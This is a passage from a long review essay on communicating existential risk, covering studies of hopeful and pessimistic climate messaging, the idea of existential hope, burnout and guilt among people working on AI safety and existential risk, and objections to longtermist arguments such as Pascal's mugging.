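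The two in-depth programmes look far more successful, but neither seems to have been tested against a control group. The studies compared participants' answers before and after each programme, so participants may have reported more engagement because they knew what the organisers wanted. A separate analysis of one programme, which encouraged educators to discuss climate change, attributed its success to participants seeing more routes to their goals, rather than to stronger belief in their own ability. If so, telling people how to do something may matter more than building their confidence.

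The hopeful messages made people more hopeful (d = 0.31). The ones that raised hope most also seemed to raise engagement most, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers removed a single study with unusually large increases in both. So even where a message raised engagement, hope may not have been the reason. The messages may also have raised hope too little to show what a large increase would do. *With a little help from my friends* suggests that short media messages may not easily give people hope about taking action, and looks at support from other people instead.

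Only three of the experimental studies measured engagement some time after the message. Hope might matter mainly because it helps people keep going, but Park, Williams and Zurba (2020) note that researchers have rarely studied whether it helps conservation workers persist. In July 2025 researchers registered plans for a newer review, *Hope in the Climate Crisis* (2025).

### When good news makes people complacent

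Good news can also reduce motivation. In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether news of this progress would encourage people. In an experiment, 431 participants each read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about emissions.

People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk from climate change and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic message. This made them less motivated to reduce emissions. Hornsey and Fielding also found that good news did not make people feel more able to help, contrary to what supporters of hopeful messages had predicted.

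This is stronger evidence against reassurance than against hope. The optimistic message was that things were improving, which gave people less reason to worry and no new way to help. News that countries have far fewer nuclear weapons than in the 1980s might have the same effect on people who were thinking of joining a disarmament campaign.

Other researchers ran three American experiments in which people received the same climate appeal with different endings. In the first, 200 people read a text that ended either optimistically or pessimistically. In the second, 449 people watched a video in which only the last six seconds differed, then read a matching conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 7, the pessimistic ending raised estimates of the risk slightly, from 5.20 to 5.66 in the first experiment and from 5.17 to 5.56 in the second. The first difference was just short of statistical significance.

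The third experiment, with 1,115 people, added a fatalistic ending, which said it was too late to turn things around. The researchers asked participants whether their own actions influenced climate change, and the answers were nearly the same after all three endings. So the fatalistic ending did not make people feel more helpless, at least immediately, and the pessimistic ending did not make them feel more capable.

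The researchers nevertheless concluded that pessimistic endings strengthen people's belief that their actions matter, because these endings aroused stronger emotions and people with stronger emotions held this belief more firmly. This inference has the same weakness as the indirect effect of MacAskill's lecture on effort, since people who already believe they can make a difference may find climate appeals more moving.

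None of the three experiments measured what people did. In a later experiment, researchers asked 1,998 Americans about donations, using material from a real campaign to protect birds. People who read about the loss of three billion birds were more willing to donate than people who read about species whose numbers had grown. This experiment again compared a problem with a success, and a charity may seem to need less money if its birds are recovering.

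In a study during the Covid-19 pandemic, negative climate messages such as "code red for humanity" could mobilise people less than positive ones, even when an opportunity to take a specific and effective action followed. Young people interviewed for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people* disagreed about hopeful messages. One thought that a hopeful message would make people feel that things were already improving, and so less inclined to change. Another asked why anyone should keep trying if all they ever saw was bad news. Both concerns are plausible, and they suggest reporting progress as evidence that an action works while also saying what remains to be done.

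### Existential hope

Philosophers have given hope a technical meaning that does not involve feelings. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They call the opposite, an event after which there is much more expected value than before, an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

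Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Suppose that a free humanity has an 80% chance of a future worth 100 units, and otherwise a future worth nothing. The expected value is 80. Now suppose that life under the regime is worth nothing, but that humanity has a 5% chance of escaping and recovering its earlier prospects. The expected value under the regime is

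0.05 × 80 = 4.

The takeover reduces expected value from 80 to 4, so it is an existential catastrophe. An escape would raise it back to 80, so it would be an existential eucatastrophe. The 5% chance of escape is the existential hope. If the regime made escape impossible, the remaining 4 units would be lost, which would be a second existential catastrophe.

Expected value can rise this sharply only if the event was unlikely. If the chance of escape had been 90%, expected value under the regime would already have been 72, and escaping would have added only 8. In general, if no outcome has negative value, an event with probability *p* can multiply expected value by at most 1/*p*, so an event that multiplies it by ten must have had a probability of 10% or less. Existential hope therefore has little to do with optimism, because the events that would most improve our prospects are ones nobody should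 have expected.

An existential eucatastrophe does not require anyone to feel hopeful. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was probably one, because it may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future, although there was no one to hope for it. They also mean objective probabilities, so an event must change the actual chances. Discovering that our chances were always better than we thought would be good news, but not a eucatastrophe.

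Existential hope adds a second aim alongside preventing catastrophes. Greaves calls it the natural inverse of existential catastrophe, covering events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that in practice some people try to identify and avert particular threats, while others try to increase existential hope by steering towards a world that is well prepared for whatever comes.

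Later users of the term "existential hope" have brought it closer to the everyday meaning of hope. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, uses it for a programme that encourages people to imagine good futures. SJ Beard, who co-wrote the history *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, took up the idea in a 2025 book. Imagining a good future creates existential hope in the original sense only if it leads someone to act, because imagining that future does not by itself change how likely it is.

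### A good future without a route

A description of a wonderful future gives people a goal. In Snyder's account of hope, they also need a route to it and a belief that they can follow that route. Many such descriptions leave out both, including some essays by leaders of AI companies. People might fill in the missing parts themselves, or they might enjoy the description and do nothing.

Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, tested a description of this kind on 382 Americans. Some read a blog post about a bright 2040 in which people had worked together to deal with climate change. Burning fossil fuels was illegal, animals and rivers had legal protection, and investment in farming had helped local ecosystems recover. The post focused on the world of 2040 and what society had achieved, rather than on what a reader could do now. Others read about a dark 2040, and a control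 group read about hand washing.

The table shows average answers on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Bright future | Dark future | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | 3.99 | 2.52 | 3.55 |
| Ability to imagine a better world | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.19 |
| Arguing against the text | 3.57 | 3.09 | 2.86 |
| Intention to act on climate change | 3.78 | 4.20 | 3.65 |

Neither the bright future nor the dark one clearly increased people's intention to act. But with about 95 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more, and hopeful messages usually have far smaller effects.

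Readers of the bright future were clearly more hopeful than the control group only if they already had an above-average belief that people could tackle climate change together. That belief is a part of hope that the text left out. Readers also argued against the bright future more than the control group argued against the handwashing text. That may be partly because handwashing is uncontroversial. The difference in how much readers argued against the bright and dark futures was also small enough to be due to chance. But parents in the trial of AI-written letters from 2050 reacted similarly, judging the good future less likely after reading a vivid account of it.

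People may respond better to a future they imagine themselves. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 413 and 440 people. Some participants imagined a future in which the world had largely dealt with climate change, chose pictures that matched it, and wrote a description. The exercise made them more hopeful in both experiments, and more hopeful participants had stronger intentions to take collective action.

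Daysh and colleagues treat this as an indirect effect of imagining a good future on action, but people who felt more hopeful may already have been more willing to act. The researchers also measured intentions rather than actions. Still, people who write their own description can choose a future they find believable, so they have less reason to argue with it. They may also think about how the world got there, which a ready-made description leaves out. In the first experiment, participants also had to accept that human activity was at least partly responsible for climate change, so they may have found it easier than most people to see what would need to change.

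A route to 2040 is easier to imagine than one to the distant future Bostrom describes. A reader can vote for a ban on fossil fuels or install a solar panel, but nobody alive can do much to design a civilisation that might exist in a million years. The step people can take towards it now is to prevent particular catastrophes. If advocates want a picture of that civilisation to give people hope in Snyder's sense, they therefore have to connect it to something more ordinary, such as a law on synthetic DNA, and explain how listeners could help pass it.

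## Compassion fatigue and despair among committed people

Someone who helps pass a law on synthetic DNA may spend years reading about engineered viruses and how many people they could kill. Advocates need people to start this kind of work and keep doing it. When committed people lose the energy or will to go on, others often blame compassion fatigue, a term from nursing and trauma therapy.

### From hospital wards to news audiences

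Compassion fatigue is exhaustion and a reduced capacity to care after repeated exposure to others' suffering. Carla Joinson used the term in a 1992 nursing article about emergency staff who seemed to have lost their ability to nurture patients. In 1995 the psychologist Charles Figley applied it to therapists. He thought people who listen to trauma survivors day after day can develop similar symptoms, such as intrusive images and avoidance of reminders. He called this secondary traumatic stress.

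Researchers usually measure compassion fatigue with the Professional Quality of Life Scale, a questionnaire with 30 statements about the past 30 days. Ten statements concern secondary traumatic stress and ten concern burnout, which together make up compassion fatigue. The other ten concern the satisfaction people get from helping.

Burnout is a response to chronic stress at work. The psychologist Christina Maslach described it as exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of achieving little. An accountant can burn out without meeting anyone who suffers, so a nurse's high score for compassion fatigue may partly reflect burnout from long shifts. Compassion fade differs from both because it depends on how many people need help and can affect someone hearing about a problem for the first time.

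Journalists and charities use "compassion fatigue" more loosely, for members of the public who have seen too much suffering in the news. Kinnick, Krugman and Cameron (1996) surveyed Americans by telephone about AIDS, homelessness, violent crime and child abuse. They concluded that compassion fatigue depends more on the situation than on personality, and that the mass media are a leading cause of it. But a survey taken at one time cannot establish causes, since people may find reports about homelessness tiresome because they have already stopped caring about it.

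In *Compassion Fatigue* (1999), Susan Moeller blamed compassion fatigue on formulaic and sensational reporting, in which each famine has to look worse than the last to get any coverage. Her case studies document how American media reported disasters more than how audiences reacted. David Campbell, who writes about photography and politics, later called compassion fatigue a myth that people had repeated far more often than they had tested.

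If Moeller was right about audiences, the tenth warning about extinction should move people less than the first. That is plausible, but attention can also lapse without long exposure, as interest in *The Day After* did within weeks of one broadcast.

Figley's account of therapists who treat disaster survivors fits few of the people who work on existential risk. A researcher on nuclear policy, for example, studies a disaster that has not happened. Maslach and Gomes (2006) describe a closer case in an essay on peace activists, who have to keep in mind large and frightening problems that most of society would rather ignore. Burnout is probably a better term than compassion fatigue for what such people risk.

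### When no effort is enough

People who overcome scope neglect may find the result hard to live with. Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, described this in *On caring*. In his example, a student named Daniel hears about the birds harmed by the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and decides that he would spend three minutes, or $3, to save one. He multiplies this by the thousands of birds in the oil and finds that saving them all is worth two months' hard work or $50,000 to him.

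Daniel then thinks about hunger, disease, war and the future of humanity. By the same reasoning, solving these is worth more to him than all his time and money, and he realises that he "can't possibly do enough". He doesn't give the $50,000 to the birds, because other problems are more important. This difficulty didn't arise for the shoppers in Atlanta, who offered about $80 however many birds they would save.

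The argument from the size of the future raises the stakes much further. Take the earlier example of a project worth a hundred million lives in expectation, and suppose that one person completes it over a career of 80,000 hours. Each hour of work is then worth

10⁸ ÷ 80,000 = 1,250 lives.

By this calculation, a free Sunday costs 10,000 lives. Someone who believed that could hardly enjoy one.

It is a mistake to ignore how an hour of rest affects the hours of work around it. At 50 weeks a year, a person who works 70 hours a week and burns out after five years works 17,500 hours, while one who works 40 hours a week for 30 years works 60,000. The size of the future multiplies the value of both totals by the same number, so if the longer career accomplishes more when a thousand lives are at stake, it also accomplishes more when 10¹⁶ are.

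Working very long weeks may not add much output, even in the short run. The economist John Pencavel (2014) studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that those who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Research is very different from making shells, but there is no obvious reason why fatigue would harm it less.

If someone expects the next five years to decide everything, working 56 hours a week could be better than working 40, because the 25 years of work they might lose afterwards count for little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has written that he worked hardest when he thought humanity's chances were around even, and that he knowingly burned himself out to some degree.

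Resting in order to work better can also cause worry. A person who takes an evening off only because it raises their output may wonder whether half an evening would have been enough. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2025) points readers to a warning from within effective altruism (EA) that aiming for the minimum of self-care is dangerous.

Soares wrote that guilt seemed a poor motivator in the long term and that he would rather people joined the effort proudly. In a later post he advised readers to stop matching their mood to the state of the world. He imagined an internal "grim-o-meter" with a limited range. Anyone who set it by the number of people dying and the danger to humanity's future would leave it at the maximum for life. He thought people should become grim when the task in front of them gets hard, and relax when they can.

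Together, the two posts advise readers to use numbers to decide what to do, but not how to feel. This advice is hard to follow, since people who have just worked out how much good they are failing to do tend to feel bad about it. But feeling grim all the time seems to have little practical use, since the more hopeless people in Saalwirth's German surveys were no more active than the rest.

### Yudkowsky's "death with dignity"

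Yudkowsky wrote in a post on 1 April 2022 that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve the AI alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He expected everyone to die as a result. Most of the post was serious, despite the date and a joke at the end. He saw that people might lose the will to work if doubling the chance of survival only took it from about 0% to about 0%, and suggested that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity".

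He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving), with each doubling of the odds adding one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second improvement is worth about 170 times as much in expected value.

Yudkowsky's measure gives people who expect to fail something they can still achieve. It also leaves out the size of the future, because doubling the odds counts the same whether 10¹⁶ people or nobody would come afterwards. He told readers not to invest all their emotion in a reward they probably wouldn't get, but warned them against lying about the odds or gambling on an unlikely scheme as though it had to work.

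*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement by a reader, presents the idea as a way to avoid inaction. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, even if they care a great deal about the outcome. They may become depressed, or stay in a well-paid technology job and spend the money on themselves. Ideally they would change their psychology, but few people manage it.

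Some readers thought the phrase "die with dignity" would cause the paralysis it was meant to prevent. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found the name demotivating because it suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He proposed "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly works out which unlikely cards could still win the game and prepares for them. Ladish added that thinking about a glorious future "helps me get up each morning".

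Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed about the odds. In *Success without dignity* he wrote that humanity's chances were not stuck at a very low level and that every improvement helped. He added that he did not mean anyone to relax, because extra effort is most valuable when things could go either way. He then felt he had to link to his advice on avoiding burnout. Better odds may relieve despair, but they also make each hour of work count for more, which can make rest feel harder to justify.

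In his earlier essay *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky asked for less immediate effort. The essay closed a series in which he argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He described his mood as a mixture of urgency, confusion and hesitation, and said that the right reaction was to sit down and think. Since nobody knew which actions would help and which would do harm, he asked readers to do what was clearly useful and otherwise prepare for later opportunities, for example by learning about AI or moving into a relevant career.

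This gives readers permission not to solve everything at once. It also fits his forecast at the time, which gave about a 50% chance that AI would transform the world by 2060, since people can't work in a state of emergency for decades. In Witte's terms, however, he describes an enormous threat and gives people little they can do about it yet. Vigilance also has no natural end, so a conscientious reader could find it as tiring as action.

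### Joanna Macy's workshops

Antinuclear activists faced similar despair forty years earlier. Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism, began running workshops for them in the late 1970s and described the method in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983). She believed that people who suppress their dread of nuclear war also lose energy and the ability to think clearly. In her workshops, participants told each other about their fear and grief. Macy encouraged them to see these feelings as a sign of their connection to other people, and then had them plan what they would do.

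Macy thought that people recovered the strength to act by grieving in a group. Yudkowsky gave almost the opposite advice, telling readers who needed to break down to do so in private or with a trusted friend, because the public might otherwise associate his view of the danger with people who cannot control their emotions.

Macy also used future generations differently from Bostrom and Ord. In one exercise, half the participants played people from several generations in the future, who asked the other half what it had been like to live in such a dangerous time and where they had found the strength to act. The future people listened gratefully, and the exercise didn't depend on how many of them there would be. A participant could leave feeling that someone would appreciate a modest effort, which is hard to feel when every hour is equated with 1,250 lives.

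The evidence for Macy's workshops comes mainly from organisers' and participants' accounts. People who sign up for a weekend on despair already feel it and want help, so their accounts do not show that the general public is suppressing the same grief. Participants may also benefit from the company rather than from expressing grief, as some people at the climate march seem to have done.

### Burnout among activists

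The frightening problems Maslach and Gomes describe are only part of why activists burn out. Chen and Gorski (2015) interviewed 22 social justice and human rights activists who had experienced burnout. Many described a culture of selflessness in which people who looked after themselves, or even talked about doing so, seemed less committed. In a later study, Gorski and colleagues interviewed 17 animal rights activists, who also blamed their burnout on conflict with other activists.

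These studies interviewed only people who had burned out, so they can't show how common burnout is or why other activists avoid it. But they suggest that how a movement treats its members matters as well as the size of its cause. Daniel's belief that he can never do enough would probably do more harm in an organisation that admires people for never stopping.

### Surveys of effective altruists and AI safety workers

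The most recent survey of people who work on existential risk had only 80 respondents, including some who work on factory farming or on building the effective altruism movement. Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the survey, discussed it with Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours. The table gives the share of respondents who reported each problem.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
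|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

About half (52%) said that such problems had reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Guilt was about twice as common as hopelessness, which is more consistent with worry that no effort is enough than with despair about the odds. However, people with these problems may be more likely to answer a survey about them. The published percentages also combine people who work on extinction risk with people who work on other causes, such as chicken welfare.

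The figures resemble those for young academics. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of PhD students. Researchers asked these questions in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the strain may come from ordinary career pressures.

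Job insecurity, and not only existential risk itself, may contribute to the strain on people in AI safety. The field is better funded than most of academia, but many newcomers move between fellowships that last only a few months, and having to reapply for a job that often is a reason to be anxious whatever they think about extinction. Among 647 people who had completed AI safety and governance fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one.

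Earlier surveys covered effective altruists in general. The first, from 2018, received 303 responses. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* reports that respondents worked 16,737 hours in two weeks and lost 1,758 to mental illness, or about one hour lost for every ten worked. People more involved in the movement had slightly better mental health, but the difference could have been due to chance. Mental disorders were so common among respondents that either the movement or the survey must have attracted people who had them, and the researchers could not tell which.

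Another 352 people answered a survey in 2021, most often reporting depression and anxiety. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* says the survey was meant to learn about members of the effective altruism (EA) community who struggle with their mental health, so it does not show how common such problems are. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group therapy programmes for effective altruists, has since invited the whole community to take a new survey. The organisation also reports strong improvements in well-being over 12 weeks among more than 150 participants in its programmes. However, people often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway.

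The largest and most representative source is the general EA Survey of 2022, in which most respondents said that involvement in effective altruism had a neutral or positive effect on their mental health. Wise and colleagues, who published this analysis through the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledge that people who left after bad experiences are probably under-represented, and they know of no study comparing effective altruists with similar people outside the movement. Concern about AI has grown since 2022, so the answers might differ now.

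### Whether a great future sustains people or adds to their guilt

Others in the movement support Ladish's view that the prospect of a glorious future keeps him going. One psychologist among them argued that people who already accept the danger need a positive picture of the long-term future to avoid burnout and fatalism, even if a plain warning works better on newcomers. Wise and colleagues suggest more ordinary benefits, such as that shared goals help people make friends and clear priorities can free them from worrying about everything else. Someone who worried about their own carbon emissions might worry less after deciding that other problems matter more.

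The same commitment can also make people feel inadequate. Wise and colleagues think that high-stakes projects can be a heavy psychological burden, and that it is easy to feel not good enough in a movement that values achievement. A belief in enormous stakes may be the reason someone changes careers, so it would be hard to remove the strain without losing some of the motivation.

The 2022 survey is the closest thing to a test of these two views. It found no significant difference between people focused on the long-term future and people focused on nearer problems, such as global poverty, in how the movement affected their mental health. If thinking about a vast future either protected people or harmed them greatly, the two groups should have answered differently. But the longtermists who suffered most might already have left the movement, and respondents answered about the movement as a whole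 rather than the argument about the future's size.

Opposite effects could also cancel out in an average. One reader of Yudkowsky's post cried and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. Another said that learning how little anyone knew about solving the problem had finally convinced them to work on it.

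## Objections to invoking a vast future

People who accept the argument from the size of the future struggle with guilt and exhaustion. Many others reject it because they think it is unsound or that making it does harm. Even mistaken objections matter to advocates, since people rarely act on an argument they distrust.

### Pascal's mugging

A common complaint is that anyone can justify anything by multiplying a huge value by a tiny probability. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds money worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 10¹⁸ extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁶ that he will do it. The expected gain is

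10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could simply have promised more.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague is about to kill everyone. He says the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so buying him a pint would save humanity. The descendant thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that this is true. But he accepts Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation, and he buys it.

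Applied to real advocates, the objection has three steps:

1. Advocates multiply a very large number of future lives by a very small change in probability.
2. Anyone could use the same method to demand anything, by naming a large enough number.
3. Listeners therefore have good reason to ignore the calculation and distrust the person presenting it.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom gave critics a good example by claiming that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth far more than a billion lives.

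The usual reply to the Pascal's mugging objection is that the risks are not tiny. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and nobody gave one in a sextillion. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accepts that the mugging problem is a reasonable worry in general, but thinks it has little to do with AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

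Pointing out that the risk of catastrophe is high doesn't fully answer the objection that people are being asked to act on a tiny chance of a huge benefit, known as a "Pascal's mugging". Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines a stranger who says that everyone has a 50% chance of going to hell and that giving him your wallet would prevent it. The danger is very likely, but handing over the wallet almost certainly makes no difference. The case for acting depends on the chance that a person's contribution averts the catastrophe. Thornley thinks this chance is high enough for people who work on AI safety, but advocates have to argue for that separately from the size of the risk.

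Suppose that 10,000 people together reduce a 10% risk of extinction to 9%. On average, each of them lowers it by

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = one in a million.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that people sensibly act on probabilities of this size all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots plan for an engine failure before every take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the Earth, although the chance of a collision is about one in a million or less per century. Few people would say that these pilots and astronomers have fallen for Pascal's mugging.

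Pilots and astronomers, however, can base their estimates on long records. One commenter on the post suggested that a small probability should worry us mainly when little evidence supports it, because the true figure could then be many times smaller. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to estimates of AI risk for this reason. They think that calling the risk high only avoids the problem and leaves open what to do about more speculative dangers.

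Price answers that safety decisions often depend on expert judgement. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had a large statistical trial to rely on. But those engineers knew the shuttle well, while nobody has yet seen the kind of AI system that might cause extinction. The success of the mugging objection therefore depends largely on how far people trust the experts' estimates.

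Researchers do not seem to have tested how listeners react to appeals to a vast future. One commenter suggested that people may protect themselves from con men by rejecting promises of enormous benefits with uncertain probabilities, but he dropped his plan to study this. If he is right, citing a larger number of future lives could make an advocate less believable.

### Sacrificing people alive now

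At the end of Balfour's dialogue, the mugger warns Pascal's descendant that existential risk will now outweigh everything else in his decisions, and asks whether he is prepared to kill. Émile Torres raised a similar concern in earnest in *Against Longtermism*, a 2021 *Aeon* essay, expressing the fear that longtermists would neglect or even harm people alive now for the sake of a much larger number later. The philosopher Alice Crary has argued in *Radical Philosophy* that longtermism draws attention away from the political and economic arrangements that cause suffering today.

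Cremer and Kemp think that someone could recommend sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a good future if they believed that the future is worth vastly more than the present, that the right action is always the one with the highest expected value, and that harming or neglecting some people now could make a good future slightly more likely.

An essay on *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books (2021) raises the question of how much the living would have to give up. If each century of civilisation has the same value, *V*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, humanity can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, so the expected value of its future is *V*/*r*.

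| Risk per century | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6V |
| 1 in 12 | 12V |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000V |

The safer humanity becomes, the more it gains from halving the remaining risk. Reducing the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12 adds 6V, and halving it again adds 12V. The essay concludes that this reasoning would have us keep spending until we were bankrupt and would make us "moral slaves" to the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have similarly argued that following it would mean spending more than citizens would accept. Ord has replied to them.

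The table assumes that each reduction in risk is permanent. If a project halved the risk for this century only, and the risk then returned to 1 in 6, the gain would be worth about half a century instead of six centuries. Most real projects, such as a better vaccine factory, are closer to the temporary case. The essay also acknowledges that Ord's actual proposals are modest. He suggests that humanity spend at least as much on protecting itself from its own technology as it spends on ice cream.

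The best reply to Torres is that treating generations impartially does not require doing whatever produces a better total. A surgeon can believe that all her patients matter equally and still refuse to kill one to save five with his organs. Similarly, someone can count people in the year 3000 equally with people today but hold that nobody may kill, deceive or coerce the living to benefit future people. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the actions they recommend, such as funding research, don't require violating such limits. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers against thinking that the high stakes entitle them to do whatever it takes.

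Moral limits may not prevent people from using a vast future to justify atrocities. Many people who believe in such limits think they give way when enough is at stake, so that it would be right, for example, to torture one person to save a city. If a million lives can override a limit, 10¹⁶ lives seem bound to override it too. A defender can answer that a real atrocity would cause certain harm for a very uncertain gain, but this relies on judgement about particular cases and offers no firm protection.

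Limits on harming people also do not stop anyone from neglecting them. A donor who moves her money from malaria nets to research on engineered viruses violates nobody's rights, but some children may die who would otherwise have lived. All charitable giving involves such choices, but the argument from the size of the future can favor future people every time. The reply does not answer that part of Torres's complaint.

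Cremer and Kemp worry more about governments than donors. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still underpin much of the country's surveillance. Governments could use a threat to humanity's entire future to justify far more. Bostrom himself has described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, in case someone gains access to a technology that could destroy civilisation. Mentioning future generations adds to the justification for such powers, but governments could also seize them by citing only the danger to people alive now, as they did during the Cold War.

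### A shared concern and a contested ideology

Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but far fewer people share the moral views that advocates often use to explain why. Cremer and Kemp call these views the techno-utopian approach. They think it has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s, and they identify three main parts:

- **Transhumanism** is the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, such as much longer lives or minds that run on computers.
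- **Total utilitarianism** judges outcomes by total well-being, which people can increase by creating more happy lives as well as by improving existing ones.
- **Strong longtermism** makes the far future the most important consideration in what we do today.

Together, these views suggest that most possible value lies in a technologically advanced future, and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to reach it. By Bostrom's definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if it lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years but made no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put such a world in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

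Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that these views are unusual. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Most research on existential risk takes place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires pay for much of it. Cremer and Kemp think it is undemocratic and dangerous for such a small group to decide which risks everyone should take.

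In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who prioritised existential risk were far more likely than the British public to find extinction uniquely bad. This fits this account, but it doesn't show that such moral views put other people off. The field's concentration at a few universities might have more to do with where the first donors and professors happened to be.

Some defenders reply that nobody has to accept every part of the view. Cremer and Kemp say they are describing an ideal type, a simplified model that individual writers match to different degrees. Parfit, for example, expected people who were not utilitarians to agree with him. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories condemn extinction, but they think few of these theories support strong longtermism, which makes a much larger claim.

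Ord tries to avoid the dispute by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then spend a long time discussing what kind of future they want, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. A ban on a new technology might protect or destroy that potential, depending on what one values. But they agree that this difficulty hardly arises for extinction, because almost any view of a good future requires someone to be there.

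They therefore suggest studying how likely extinction is, and how to prevent it, separately from the ethics of why it would be bad. They also want citizens' assemblies to judge proposed policies. A virologist could then work with someone who rejects longtermism, because they could improve a vaccine without first agreeing on the value of unborn people. But they would face that question again when they asked for money, since how much society should spend depends partly on whether future people count. Citizens' assemblies cannot consult future people, although members could be asked to keep those people's interests in mind.

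Advocates who want a broad coalition, including longtermists, can present the size of the future as one reason to prevent extinction and make clear that their allies may have others. The nuclear freeze campaign attracted millions of people without asking them to agree on population ethics.

### Attention to present harms

Critics also object that warnings about the distant future divert attention from people suffering now. This dispute has been especially sharp over AI, which can already reproduce prejudice or spread false information. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The article also criticises wealthy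 countries for worrying about future suffering while knowing little about actual suffering in poorer ones.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment, and more investment leads people to neglect present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. The success of ChatGPT may have separately caused both the investment and the fear. Companies with more money may still care about present harms that damage their reputation.

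Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity make the public less concerned about its present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

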